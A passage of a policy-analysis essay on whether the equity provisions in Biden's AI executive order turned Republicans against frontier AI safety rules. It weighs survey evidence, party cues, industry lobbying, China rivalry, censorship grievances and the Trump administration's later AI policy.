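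Ali and colleagues repeated the experiment in March 2021, after Biden had taken office, with a stronger message that gave state figures on how much harder the disease had hit Black residents. This time the message had no detectable effect on Republicans, whose support was already lower without it. In the control group, Republican approval of the wealth tax had fallen by more than 10 points since October, about as much as the racial message had lowered it then. The message still lowered support for the two taxes among non-Republicans.

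To explain this, Ali and colleagues suppose that people can read a policy as race-neutral or as a transfer to another racial group, and aren't sure which reading is right. A racial message makes the second reading seem likelier. In simplified form, the effect on one person's support is:

change in support = λ × (1 − π) × (R − N)

π is how strongly the person already favours the racial reading, from 0 to 1. R and N are how much they would like the policy under the racial and neutral readings. Both depend on the person's own preferences and on where they think their party stands. The weight λ is how much they learn from the message. It equals σ² / (σ² + s²), where σ² is their uncertainty about the right reading and s² is how unreliable they think the message is. λ ranges from near 0 for someone whose mind is made up to near 1 for someone who is very unsure.

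To use invented numbers, suppose a Republican's support for a policy would be 20 points lower under the racial reading. If he is unsure at first, with λ at 0.5 and π at 0.2, the message lowers his support by 8 points. Once everyone knows that his party opposes the policy as a racial giveaway, λ might be 0.1 and π 0.95, and the same message lowers his support by 0.1 points.

If AI policy works this way, equity language would have reduced Republican support mostly early on, while Republicans were still working out where their party stood. Trump promised to cancel the order only a month after Harris's London speech, so that period may have been short. After that, Republicans could follow Trump. A later poll would find little effect from equity wording even if the wording had mattered at first, which makes the argument hard to test now.

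The study also gives two reasons to expect a small effect. First, Republican support fell by 10 points after a change of president, without any racial message, which would fit with Biden's signature alone being enough to turn Republicans against the AI order. Second, the racial message most clearly reduced support for taxes, where it is obvious who pays, and in 2021 it did not reduce support for universal health insurance or a job guarantee. A rule to stop someone building a pathogen protects everyone, so it is more like the universal programmes than the taxes. These analogies are loose, though, and Ali and colleagues built their model to fit a pattern they had already found, so that pattern doesn't count as a test of the model.

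### Party cues and hostile labels

Older experiments on party cues point the same way. In studies published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students either a generous or a harsh welfare policy and told some of them which party in Congress backed it. When students weren't told, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the harsh one. Those who were told followed their party almost regardless of the policy's content, and denied that the endorsement had influenced them. The political scientist Stephen Nicholson later found that an endorsement from the other party's leader can affect people's opinions more than one from their own side. On this evidence, Biden's name would have been enough to shape Republicans' views of his order, even without a cue from Trump.

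A label may also work as a party cue. *Critical race theory: how policy language differentially engages symbolic racism and partisanship* (2024) reports an experiment on support for teaching about race in public schools. Some participants read a description that used the phrase "critical race theory", which Republican leaders had attacked for several years, and others read different descriptions of similar teaching. The researchers ran the experiment because they suspected that the phrase brings out party loyalty as well as racial attitudes.

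If labels do work that way, "woke AI" might turn Republicans against model testing. Much of the lost support could then come from the label opponents choose, such as Ted Cruz's "woke AI 'safety' standards", so leaving equity provisions out of a safety rule would protect it only partly. But the label would probably be less convincing when applied to a rule without those provisions. A hostile name for lessons about race is easy to believe because the lessons really are about race.

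### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

One reason for joining the two kinds of risk was the fear that talk of catastrophe would distract people from present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this fear in three experiments in which 10,800 people read news headlines about AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, reports that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms.

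The White House therefore didn't need to mention bias every time it mentioned bioweapons to keep the public concerned about bias. But according to the review, the finding is about individuals and doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislature can hold only so many hearings, and a congresswoman such as Zoe Lofgren could reasonably think that a bill on hypothetical disasters took time needed for a bill on discrimination.

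The coupling argument requires the opposite effect, in which reading about bias makes Republicans less willing to act against catastrophic risks. Nothing in this result suggests that one worry about AI reduces another in that way. But people can worry about a danger and still reject a rule against it because they distrust whoever proposes it.

### Asking about safety and bias separately

In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024, weeks after Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. They asked respondents how important various features were when choosing an AI service, including measures to stop AI from producing "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content" and efforts to reduce biases to ensure "fairness and equity" across different groups. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch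 expected Republicans to oppose bias reduction but perhaps accept safety measures.

Americans as a whole rated safety and bias reduction almost equally important, at 5.65 and 5.54 out of 7. For each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point ideology scale, the rating for bias reduction fell by 0.11 points, a statistically significant decline. The rating for safety fell by 0.04, which could be chance. From the most liberal position to the most conservative, the declines add up to about 0.7 points for bias reduction and 0.2 for safety.

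This is what one would see if conservatives separated the two ideas and were less supportive only of equity, with no spillover. But the gap between the two estimates is uncertain because their margins of error overlap. The same estimates suggest weaker support rather than dislike, since an otherwise average respondent at the most conservative end would still rate bias reduction at about 5.2 out of 7. The difference in that rating between women and other respondents was nearly as large as the difference between very liberal and very conservative respondents.

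Conservatives also rated the idea that AI should promote "positive societal values" as highly as liberals did. Someone worried about "woke AI" should find that idea alarming unless they assume the values would match their own.

Party added little once the study accounted for ideology. The study compares people who lean Democratic with everyone else, including independents, so it does not fully test its hypotheses about Republicans. Its questions also don't directly measure views on frontier safety. Blocking harmful content includes blocking hate speech as well as weapon recipes, and wanting a chatbot to have safeguards is different from wanting the government to require them.

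### Local officials before the Biden order

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Both waves came before the Biden order, and ChatGPT came out between them.

In 2022, 75 percent of Democratic officials and 43 percent of Republican officials surveyed agreed that the government should regulate AI. A year later, in a survey of different officials, the figures were 84 and 68 percent. The overall shift towards regulation was statistically significant, but the narrowing of the gap between the parties, from 32 points to 16, was not.

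Hatz and colleagues also asked which federal policies would benefit the country, so their results can show whether equity provisions divided the parties more than other policies did. The party gaps in the table are estimates for 2022, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Each is double the published figure, which measures the gap between a Democrat and an independent or between an independent and a Republican.

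| Policy | Support among all officials, both years | Gap between Democrats and Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 24% | 1.7 |
| Stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions | 55% | 0.8 |
| Audits of hiring software for bias | 52% | 0.8 |
| Government regulation of AI in general | 64% | 0.7 |
| Stronger antitrust rules | 58% | 0.7 |
| Rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair" | 72% | 0.6 |
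| Retraining for people who lose jobs to automation | 76% | 0.6 |
| Stricter data privacy rules | 80% | 0.4 (not significant) |

Bias audits divided the parties about as much as antitrust rules, which have nothing to do with race, and far less than universal basic income. Higher corporate taxes also divided them much more than bias audits did, with a gap of 1.3. The split over bias audits looks like the usual disagreement about how much government should do.

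The item on "safe, robust, and fair" systems is a small case of coupling, because it puts safety and fairness into one policy. It was among the most popular items and one of the less partisan ones. Republicans might have supported an item on "safe and robust" systems even more, but Hatz and colleagues didn't ask about that, or about catastrophic risk from the largest models.

Republican and Democratic officials gave almost identical answers on whether AI would increase bias and discrimination in their communities. They disagreed about what the government should do, including on policies unrelated to bias. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar partisan gap on formal regulation among state legislators in early 2022.

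Biden signed his order in October 2023, so it can't have caused a gap that existed in 2022. If a later poll finds Republicans less keen on AI regulation, only the growth in the gap since 2022 could be due to the order's equity provisions. This is most damaging to the strong version of the coupling argument, which attributes most Republican opposition to coupling. A defender could reply that Democrats had been linking AI to discrimination for years before the order, in state bills and elsewhere. But about half of these local officials said they didn't know enough to make decisions about AI, so probably few of them had followed the wording of AI bills in other states.

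The narrowing gap slightly supports the weak version. If Republicans were becoming more supportive of regulation in mid-2023, their leaders' hostility after the order looks more like a change that needs explaining. The order could explain it, but so could the election campaign, industry lobbying and Trump's own position. The survey ended too early to help distinguish between these explanations.

### Republican voters after the revocation

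A poll from spring 2025 suggests that opposition to equity provisions had not spread to AI safety as a whole among Republican voters. Gallup surveyed about 3,100 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It asked them to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Most people in both parties chose to keep the rules, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans.

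The question makes support easy because the only downside it mentions is slower progress, it doesn't name a party, and it includes data security, which is popular with nearly everyone. A specific bill would get less support after a few weeks of hostile advertising. Still, 79 percent is much higher than one would expect if most Republican voters had come to see "safety" as a Democratic word.

The Pew Research Center found in the same year that about half of the supporters of each party were more concerned than excited about AI, and that 54 percent of Republicans, but only 36 percent of Democrats, trusted the United States to regulate it effectively. In the local officials' survey, Democrats had been the ones who favoured regulation. Pew's question is different, since someone can want regulation and doubt that the current government will do it well. Still, the most likely reason for the Republican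 lead is that Trump was now president, which suggests that Republicans object less to federal power over AI when a Republican holds it.

The polls weaken the idea that Republican politicians dropped frontier-safety rules because their voters demanded it. Few of Trump's voters would have noticed if he had kept Section 4, and on a subject this technical, leaders are at least as likely to influence voters' opinions as the reverse. None of this evidence rules out spillover among policymakers.

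### An experiment that would measure spillover

None of these studies measures spillover. They show how people respond to equity language in a policy, or how they rate safety and fairness on the same day. To detect spillover, an experiment would need to show people safety and equity goals together first, then ask them later to judge a separate safety rule.

In the first stage, each Republican would read one of three bills. All three would require AI companies to report large training runs and test whether their models help people make weapons. The first would require nothing else, the second would add bias audits, and the third would add an equally costly duty unrelated to equity, such as reports on suppliers. Comparing responses to the second and third bills would separate dislike of equity from dislike of extra requirements, which wasn't possible with the rewritten bills in Idaho and Texas.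 The researchers would also randomly name a Democrat, a Republican or nobody as the sponsor, to measure the effect of a party cue by itself.

A week later, everyone would read the same new bill, which requires companies to protect their models from theft and has no equity provisions or named sponsor. If people who had read about bias audits supported the new bill less than those who had read about supplier reports, the difference would be spillover. If the bias-audit group had disliked the bill with the audits but supported the new one as much as everyone else, the harm would be collateral loss.

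If about 60 percent of Republicans support the new bill, the experiment would need about 1,500 Republicans per version to reliably detect a 5-point drop. Detecting a 2-point drop, about the size of the effect of English and Kalla's class argument, would take more than 9,000 per version. Even with a sample that large, reading one bill once is much weaker exposure than a year of speeches and news coverage, so a null result wouldn't rule out slower spillover.

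Testing politicians would be more useful, but there are far fewer of them. Each wave of the local officials' survey included about 290 Republicans. An experiment that split them between two versions of a bill could detect only effects of about 16 percentage points or more. Nobody can run an experiment on the few dozen people who write a president's AI policy, so the evidence about them has to come from their other goals and what they did once the equity language was gone.

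## Other causes of the backlash

The Republicans who shaped federal AI policy had reasons to oppose the Biden order that didn't depend on its equity provisions. One was that Biden had signed it. Technology investors who switched to Trump in 2024 saw Biden's approach to AI as a threat to their companies. Some Republicans thought any rule would help China, and many were still angry about posts that social media companies had taken down during the pandemic. If any one of these reasons would have been enough to end the frontier-safety rules, the strong version of the coupling argument is wrong, but the weak version still holds as long as the equity provisions could have added to the opposition.

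### Biden's signature

In a 2025 forum exchange, several people who work on AI safety discussed whether their own side had made the subject partisan. One participant said this had already happened to an extent, because advocates had taken technocratic proposals to whoever was in power rather than because they had let their political opinions show. The Biden administration was in power and adopted some of the proposals, and the participant thought "that alone" was enough to create lasting Republican opposition to a subject that had been fairly neutral.

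An advocate from the Center for AI Policy, the group whose draft bill *The Federalist* had attacked, doubted that the opposition would last. He attributed it mostly to general hostility to regulation and a wish to publicly reject Biden's work. In his experience, Republican staffers weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, even in 2025, but were waiting for the Trump administration's official position.

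If the lobbyist was right about the staffers, they were waiting for a cue from their party. Spillover should have made a cue unnecessary, because they would already have seen AI safety as a progressive cause. But he may have misread them, since staffers are usually polite to lobbyists and a lobbyist has reason to believe that the people he meets can be persuaded.

He also blamed the choice of an executive order. He had long advised safety advocates to insist on sponsors from both parties, and an executive order has no sponsors. He thought advocates gained little from the order, because a company could report that its model looked dangerous and then release it anyway. He argued that real protection would need further laws, and that going around Congress made those harder to pass. The first participant replied that few people had expected Congress to act soon, so an order was attractive to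 anyone who thought time was short, and that a duty to report a danger also gives a company a strong reason to reduce it.

On this account, Republicans disliked the safety rules because advocates had tied them to President Biden, not because of a section on civil rights. Biden's advisers don't seem to have thought of their work as tied to one president. One of them, Ben Buchanan, later said they had tried to build institutions, such as the AI Safety Institute, that would prepare whichever team came next.

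A link to Biden was still useful as an accusation more than a year after the revocation. In March 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising Trump on AI, wrote on X that Biden's AI staff had gone straight to the AI company Anthropic. The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site. Sacks was responding to an old clip in which another investor, Marc Andreessen, complained about who would control AI and called Biden's push to centralise it "absolutely horrifying".

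People who favour the equity explanation can answer that Republicans didn't reject every Democratic policy. Most Republicans in New York's Senate voted for a Democrat's frontier-safety bill. In June 2025, Trump amended Biden's last cybersecurity order, cutting some parts and leaving others in force. He could have amended Biden's AI order in the same way, so perhaps something in it made him less willing to do so.

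That is a reasonable point, but neither comparison is close. A state legislator is a much weaker party cue than a president. And in December 2023, long before the cybersecurity order existed, Trump had promised to cancel the AI order, and a candidate who has made that promise can't easily trim the order instead.

General hostility to regulation is harder to separate from Biden's authorship, since both would usually lead Republicans to oppose the same rules. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball expected Trump's AI policy to be sceptical of regulation. He saw an opportunity for research and testing on major risks but did not predict that Trump would take it. If Ball and the advocate were right, Republicans were rejecting regulation and Biden, and could still have accepted the idea of catastrophic risk.

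### Marc Andreessen and the investors

Marc Andreessen, who co-created the first widely used web browser, runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz. The firm invests in AI start-ups. Andreessen backed Democrats for president from Bill Clinton in 1996 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. In 2024 he endorsed Trump and gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

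Marc Andreessen has explained his political switch several times, and a White House visit in May 2024 is central to his explanation. Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reprints a long excerpt from the account he gave the New York Times in January 2025. He and Horowitz raised concerns about AI policy with senior officials. By his account, the officials answered that two or three large companies would control AI under direct government control, and that there would be no start-ups. He says that when he asked how anyone could ban open-source AI, which is "just math and code on the internet", they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do it again.

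He told the podcaster Joe Rogan much the same thing. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* gives a version in which he left the building and endorsed Trump, though the endorsement did not come until July.

This account is one side's memory of a private conversation, and the Biden order does not limit how many companies may build AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had never heard of such a plan, according to TechCrunch. But OpenAI would presumably have been one of the two or three companies, and Altman may have met different people.

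Whether Andreessen exaggerated matters less here than the dates, provided he believed roughly what he said. In June 2023, nearly five months before the order, he published an essay of almost 7,000 words against limits on AI (Fortune, 2023). The meetings may have alarmed him, but he already opposed the kind of rule that Biden went on to write.

His firm also had a financial interest. It makes money when small companies grow quickly, so it had more to fear than Google did from rules that only large companies can afford to follow. When he and Horowitz explained their endorsement of Trump, they said Biden's regulators were threatening to crush "Little Tech", according to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024). Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* calls this hollow, since Andreessen had sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest technology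 companies. Its writer thinks the two men mainly wanted access and power.

Venture capitalists gained access to AI policymaking under Trump. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 came from David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz investor, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), citing current and former aides, reports that by February 2026 senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly called the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, before anyone else outside government about moves that could affect AI companies. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, repeats a stronger claim that a former White House official made to Bloomberg, that McCune could veto AI proposals.

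AI lobbying also reached a record $130 million in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent among the big spenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026).

Industry opposition is the best-documented rival cause. Named people with a motive and money objected before the executive order existed, and some of them or their former colleagues then wrote the policy that replaced it. There is no equally concrete evidence that disliking Section 7, on equity, led Republicans to dislike the order's tests for weapons risks.

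Defenders of the equity explanation can reasonably reply that equity was among the investors' own grievances. In the New York Times interview, Andreessen complained of "Government-mandated enforcement of D.E.I." (diversity, equity and inclusion) and of officials who wanted to control AI to prevent hate speech. If these grievances helped push rich investors towards Trump, equity could have caused the backlash indirectly, through industry.

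But in the same interview, Andreessen said that the Biden administration's campaign against cryptocurrency came first, and that he decided to get into politics when officials seemed ready to do the same to AI. He listed diversity rules among his general complaints about how regulators treated business. He would probably have gotten into politics without them, since his firm invested heavily in both industries.

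Sacks also made both kinds of complaint. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in October 2025. In the same quarrel, he accused it of trying to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic states. Sacks, an investor with a commercial objection to safety rules, evidently thought the equity charge was worth adding, even against a company known mainly for warning about catastrophe.

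### What the super PACs fought over

In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and preemption of state AI laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards.

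Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

This campaign is useful evidence because the RAISE Act has no significant equity content. The network's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, once advised Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel 2025), Vlasto portrays Bores as a tool of effective altruism and asks whether people would rather have the United States or China in control of AI. So the industry will spend millions to punish Bores for writing a narrow safety bill, using arguments that don't mention equity. Its audience is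 Democrats, who would hardly have objected to equity content.

Overall spending was less impressive than the war chest. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts $72.3 million from AI-focused super PACs in the 2026 elections. Only $27.9 million came from the industry side, while $44.4 million came from groups that want stricter rules. Stan, using a different tracker, gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats.

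Most of the money also went to races that were not close contests between the parties. In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future entered three such races and lost all of them, according to Gage. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency super PACs had made themselves look powerful by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

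This money can't explain the revocation in January 2025, or anything Ted Cruz wrote in 2024, because the networks didn't exist yet. At most it could have affected later decisions, such as whether a congressman sponsored a safety bill in 2026. The threat of spending may have affected those decisions more than the spending itself. Sledge describes the method as building a huge fund and using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules. If a politician dropped a bill for fear of this, the spending records wouldn't show it.

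The industry also seems to have been willing to change its position in exchange for preemption. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, describes a 2026 federal draft that would have strengthened and funded CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, and given industry the preemption it had long wanted. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft because of the preemption. Such an offer makes sense if the main obstacle to federal safety rules is commercial, but it would not win over someone who thought the institute was a progressive censorship office.

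Industry pressure explains Republican leaders much better than it explains Republican voters. Weigel quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, as saying that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser represented "Big Tech", whose interests conflict with those of Trump's supporters. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, defended states' right to regulate AI. These Republicans wanted AI rules even though they did not favor equity provisions.

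### Rivalry with China

Opponents of AI rules often argue that China is close behind, that the leader in AI will have great military and economic power, and that anything that slows American companies therefore helps Beijing. Andreessen found early on that this argument persuaded officials, saying in July 2023 that his conversations about AI in Washington went very differently once China came up (Fortune, 2023). Two years later, at the launch of the Action Plan, Vice President JD Vance warned that if Americans "regulate ourselves to death" they should blame their own leaders.

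Of the rival causes, concern about the race with China would lead most directly to hostility toward frontier-safety rules. Those rules might delay training runs at the few companies building the largest models, which are the companies racing China. A bias audit costs an employer some money but doesn't delay any training run. A Republican who cared only about the race would have worried about the frontier-safety rules in Section 4 and ignored the equity provisions in Section 7.

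If competition with China had driven Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order, his staff would have had good reason to keep the parts of Section 4 on the security of model weights and on foreign cloud customers, or to replace them the same day. The cloud measure built on an order that Trump himself had signed the day before he left office in 2021. He revoked Biden's version along with the rest of the order.

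The release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, increased American fear of Chinese AI more than any other event, but it also came too late to have caused the revocation. DeepSeek released R1 that same day, and American markets didn't react until a week later.

Fear of China can explain why Congress hesitated to regulate AI, but it can't explain why Republicans were more hostile than Democrats, which helps the equity argument. Democrats worry about China too, and Biden had restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022. Republicans must either have believed more strongly that regulation slows companies down, which just repeats the explanation that they dislike regulation in general, or have had some other reason. In the nine Republican texts discussed earlier, China was never the first reason given.

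### The quarrel over social media

For years before Biden signed his order, Republicans had accused technology companies of silencing conservatives. In his first term, Trump threatened to strongly regulate social media platforms or close them down, according to Brookings. The quarrel grew worse during the pandemic, when companies removed posts about vaccines and the origin of the virus, and Republicans said the companies had acted under government pressure.

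Andreessen had watched some of this from Meta's board. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*, he cited as evidence the "Twitter Files", internal documents that Elon Musk released after buying Twitter; about 2,000 pages that a House committee under the Republican Jim Jordan had obtained from Facebook; and Mark Zuckerberg's account of officials shouting at his staff. Andreessen called the pressure criminal. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed the main lawsuit without settling that question, because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had caused their injuries.

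In this story, officials wanted certain opinions gone, a company's "trust and safety" department removed them, and outside researchers with federal funding helped to find them. NIST and the AI Safety Institute could be cast as the officials, the safety teams at AI companies as the moderators, and RAND as the federally funded researchers, the role Cruz gave it in his letter. The moderators had also used the word "safety" for their work. MRC Free Speech America (2024) repeated Andreessen's claim that AI companies had hired social media censors to carry on the same work, and that "trust and safety" was a disguise for it.

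The accusation also sounded more serious when applied to AI. Andreessen, quoted in UnHerd (2024), argued that AI will become a "control layer" for schools, health care and government. A biased AI system could affect how a hospital treats a patient or what a child learns, not just which posts people see. Andreessen therefore thought political control of AI might be a thousand or even a million times more dangerous than political control of social media.

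He had used the same phrase in his June 2023 essay, where he accused "partisan social engineers" of trying to impose their views on AI and warned of "thought police". So one of the most influential opponents of AI rules was already making the censorship argument before the Biden order, Harris's London speech and Google's Gemini images, which is strong evidence that the order's wording didn't create it.

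Defenders of the equity explanation might respond that this explanation is the same as theirs. The social engineers of 2023 were trying to keep hate speech out of chatbots, which is close to an equity goal. The White House had also published its blueprint on AI rights a year before the order, so Andreessen could already have associated AI policy with campaigns against discrimination.

But the two complaints aren't identical. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk handbook, and only diversity is about equity. If the defenders' reply is right, the cause was also less the Biden order than the way companies and Democrats had talked about AI for years, so redrafting a few sections of the order in October 2023 would have achieved little.

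### The reply from the ethics side

People who work on discrimination by AI systems answer that their opponents chose to make AI a culture-war subject. The July 2025 Brookings commentary makes part of this case. It argues that Trump went from complaining about censorship to demanding it, since his new rules let agencies buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "ideological bias", a term with no clear legal meaning. As an example of where this could lead, it describes letters in which Missouri's attorney general complained to four technology companies that their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

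Stewart Gloster (2025), deputy national cyber director under Biden, makes a similar argument in *Trump's Order Against 'Woke AI' Will Create Real Harm*. She accepts that every administration brings its own priorities to AI and that Gemini's images were a design failure. But she blames that failure on Google's hurry to launch rather than an ideological programme, and says a company can test and retrain a model that overcorrects. She describes "woke AI" as a culture-war slogan that Trump turned into a rule for federal purchasing.

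Neither writer discusses whether equity provisions harmed frontier-safety rules, but their point about who politicized AI is relevant. A manifesto that Andreessen published in October 2023, two weeks before the Biden order, is good evidence for that point. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his list of bad ideas, which includes "existential risk" alongside "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "sustainability" and "risk management". He had already grouped the two kinds of concern together, and would have kept doing so even if Biden had put them in separate orders.

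Other Republicans may have needed more help to see the connection between AI safety and equity goals, and Harris's London speech provided it. The ethics side is right that opponents chose to respond as they did, but that choice may have been more effective because of what the White House wrote.

The second part of the reply is that the duties weren't new. Federal law has forbidden discrimination in employment since 1964, in housing since 1968 and in lending since 1974, whether or not an employer or bank uses software. Brookings describes the Biden order as seeking accountability for unlawful discrimination, particularly in the government's own use of AI. On this view, calling Section 7 radical misrepresented it.

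This reply answers the charge of radicalism well but is weaker against the coupling argument. If the law already covered biased software, Biden could have left Section 7 out, or put it in a separate order, without removing anyone's legal protection. He would have lost the guidance and the push to enforce. The law was also less settled than the reply implies. Conservatives had long objected to the disparate-impact rules, and in April 2025 Trump told agencies to stop giving priority to enforcing them.

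The third part is the moral objection that the argument blames the people who were attacked. Civil-rights groups asked the government to prevent a documented harm, politicians attacked them for it, and now safety advocates wish those groups had not been involved. Anyone who uses the argument to accuse the groups of wrongdoing deserves this criticism, but the objection is about blame and doesn't affect whether the causal claim is true.

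Trump's Action Plan allows a rough test of spillover because it combined rules against "woke AI" with support for testing frontier models for national security risks. If putting different causes in one package turns the other party against everything in it, Democrats should have become suspicious of model testing. They don't seem to have done so. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the spillover argument, because Democrats had supported testing for years, whereas most Republicans had no settled view in 2023.

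### Which causes compete and which combine

Another cause of the backlash is an alternative to the equity explanation if it would have produced the same opposition without any equity provisions. If those provisions strengthened that cause, both contributed to the backlash.

| Cause | How it relates to equity | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's authorship | Mostly competes | Whether Republicans kept more of the Biden policies that had no equity content |
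| Dislike of regulation | Mostly competes | Whether they accept voluntary testing but reject mandates, with equity absent from both |
| Industry | Competes as a motive, combines as a message | Whether opposition rises and falls with the cost to developers |
| China | Competes | Whether critics spare rules against theft and attack rules that slow training |
| Censorship | Overlaps heavily | Whether critics relax when bias work ends but misinformation work continues |

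Industry is in both camps because investors had a commercial reason to oppose the rules and needed other arguments to persuade people who didn't share it. For example, a voter with no stake in whether start-ups can afford compliance staff may still care whether a chatbot lectures him.

How much of the backlash to attribute to each cause depends on how far the causes overlap. Suppose ten advisers decide the fate of the safety rules, and six must oppose the rules to kill them. Five object because of Biden's name or the cost to industry, and three object because of Section 7. If those three are all among the first five, the rules survive with or without Section 7. If just one of the three is not among the five, there are six opponents and the rules fail because of Section 7. Three advisers object to the equity provisions in both cases, so counting complaints can't show whether those provisions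 changed the outcome.

Later events can't easily settle the question either, because several things changed at once when Trump took office. The sponsor of federal AI policy became a Republican, friendly investors gained access to the White House, and the equity language lost its official support. In September 2026 his administration was reviewing OpenAI's Astra model before its release, and Altman called the voluntary review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). This fits the view that Republicans had objected to Biden, to mandates or to equity. It also fits the simpler explanation that officials had more to worry about than in 2023, since Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "critical" category for cyber abilities.

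The most direct evidence would be the notes and drafts of the people who decided which Biden orders to revoke. If someone had proposed keeping Section 4, those papers would contain the reasons for refusing. But Trump signed the revocation on his first day in office, so his transition team probably did most of this work beforehand, and a transition team's papers are private property that nobody has to publish.

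## What happened once equity language was removed

By the summer of 2025, the Trump administration had removed equity language from most federal AI policy. If that language had been the main reason Republicans opposed frontier-safety rules, those rules should then have become easier to pass.

The rival explanations predict different results. If the frontier-safety rules were collateral loss, removed only because they were in the same document as Section 7, Republicans should soon have brought them back separately. If Republicans objected to mandates or to the cost for industry, they should have accepted voluntary testing and kept refusing compulsory rules. Spillover is harder to test because suspicion of "AI safety" might outlive the equity provisions or fade without them, and people who make the argument rarely say how long fading should take. If easy passage of safety rules counts as proof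 that equity was the obstacle, and difficult passage counts as proof of lasting spillover, no result could disprove the argument. Better evidence comes from which rules Republicans resisted and the reasons they gave.

### Vance's speech and the renamed institute

Vice President JD Vance spoke at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after the revocation. According to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he said that his subject was AI opportunity and that "AI safety" had been the name of an earlier conference. He meant Rishi Sunak's summit, which Kamala Harris was in London to attend when she gave her "full spectrum" speech. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

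Vance disliked the word "safety", but he didn't connect it to equity. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists avoiding excessive regulation and removing ideological bias as separate items among his four priorities, along with keeping American AI the world's standard and making AI good for workers. He did accuse governments, businesses and nonprofits of pushing "ahistorical social agendas through AI", as Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy* reports, and near the end of the speech he added that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". He opposed regulation on the grounds that it would protect established companies and paralyse a promising technology.

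In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced on 3 June that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", which is close to what Ted Cruz had written to RAND the previous autumn.

The list of duties in the same statement is much less hostile. CAISI would stay inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with AI developers, lead unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security, and look for backdoors in foreign systems. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Harris's 2023 list for the institute had also included algorithmic discrimination, watermarking and privacy, all of which Lutnick left out.

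He also left out loss of human control. People who consider that the largest danger from AI will count the omission as a cut to frontier safety, but it is hard to see how a dislike of bias audits could have caused it. A simpler explanation is that he preferred to focus on risks that testers can already demonstrate.

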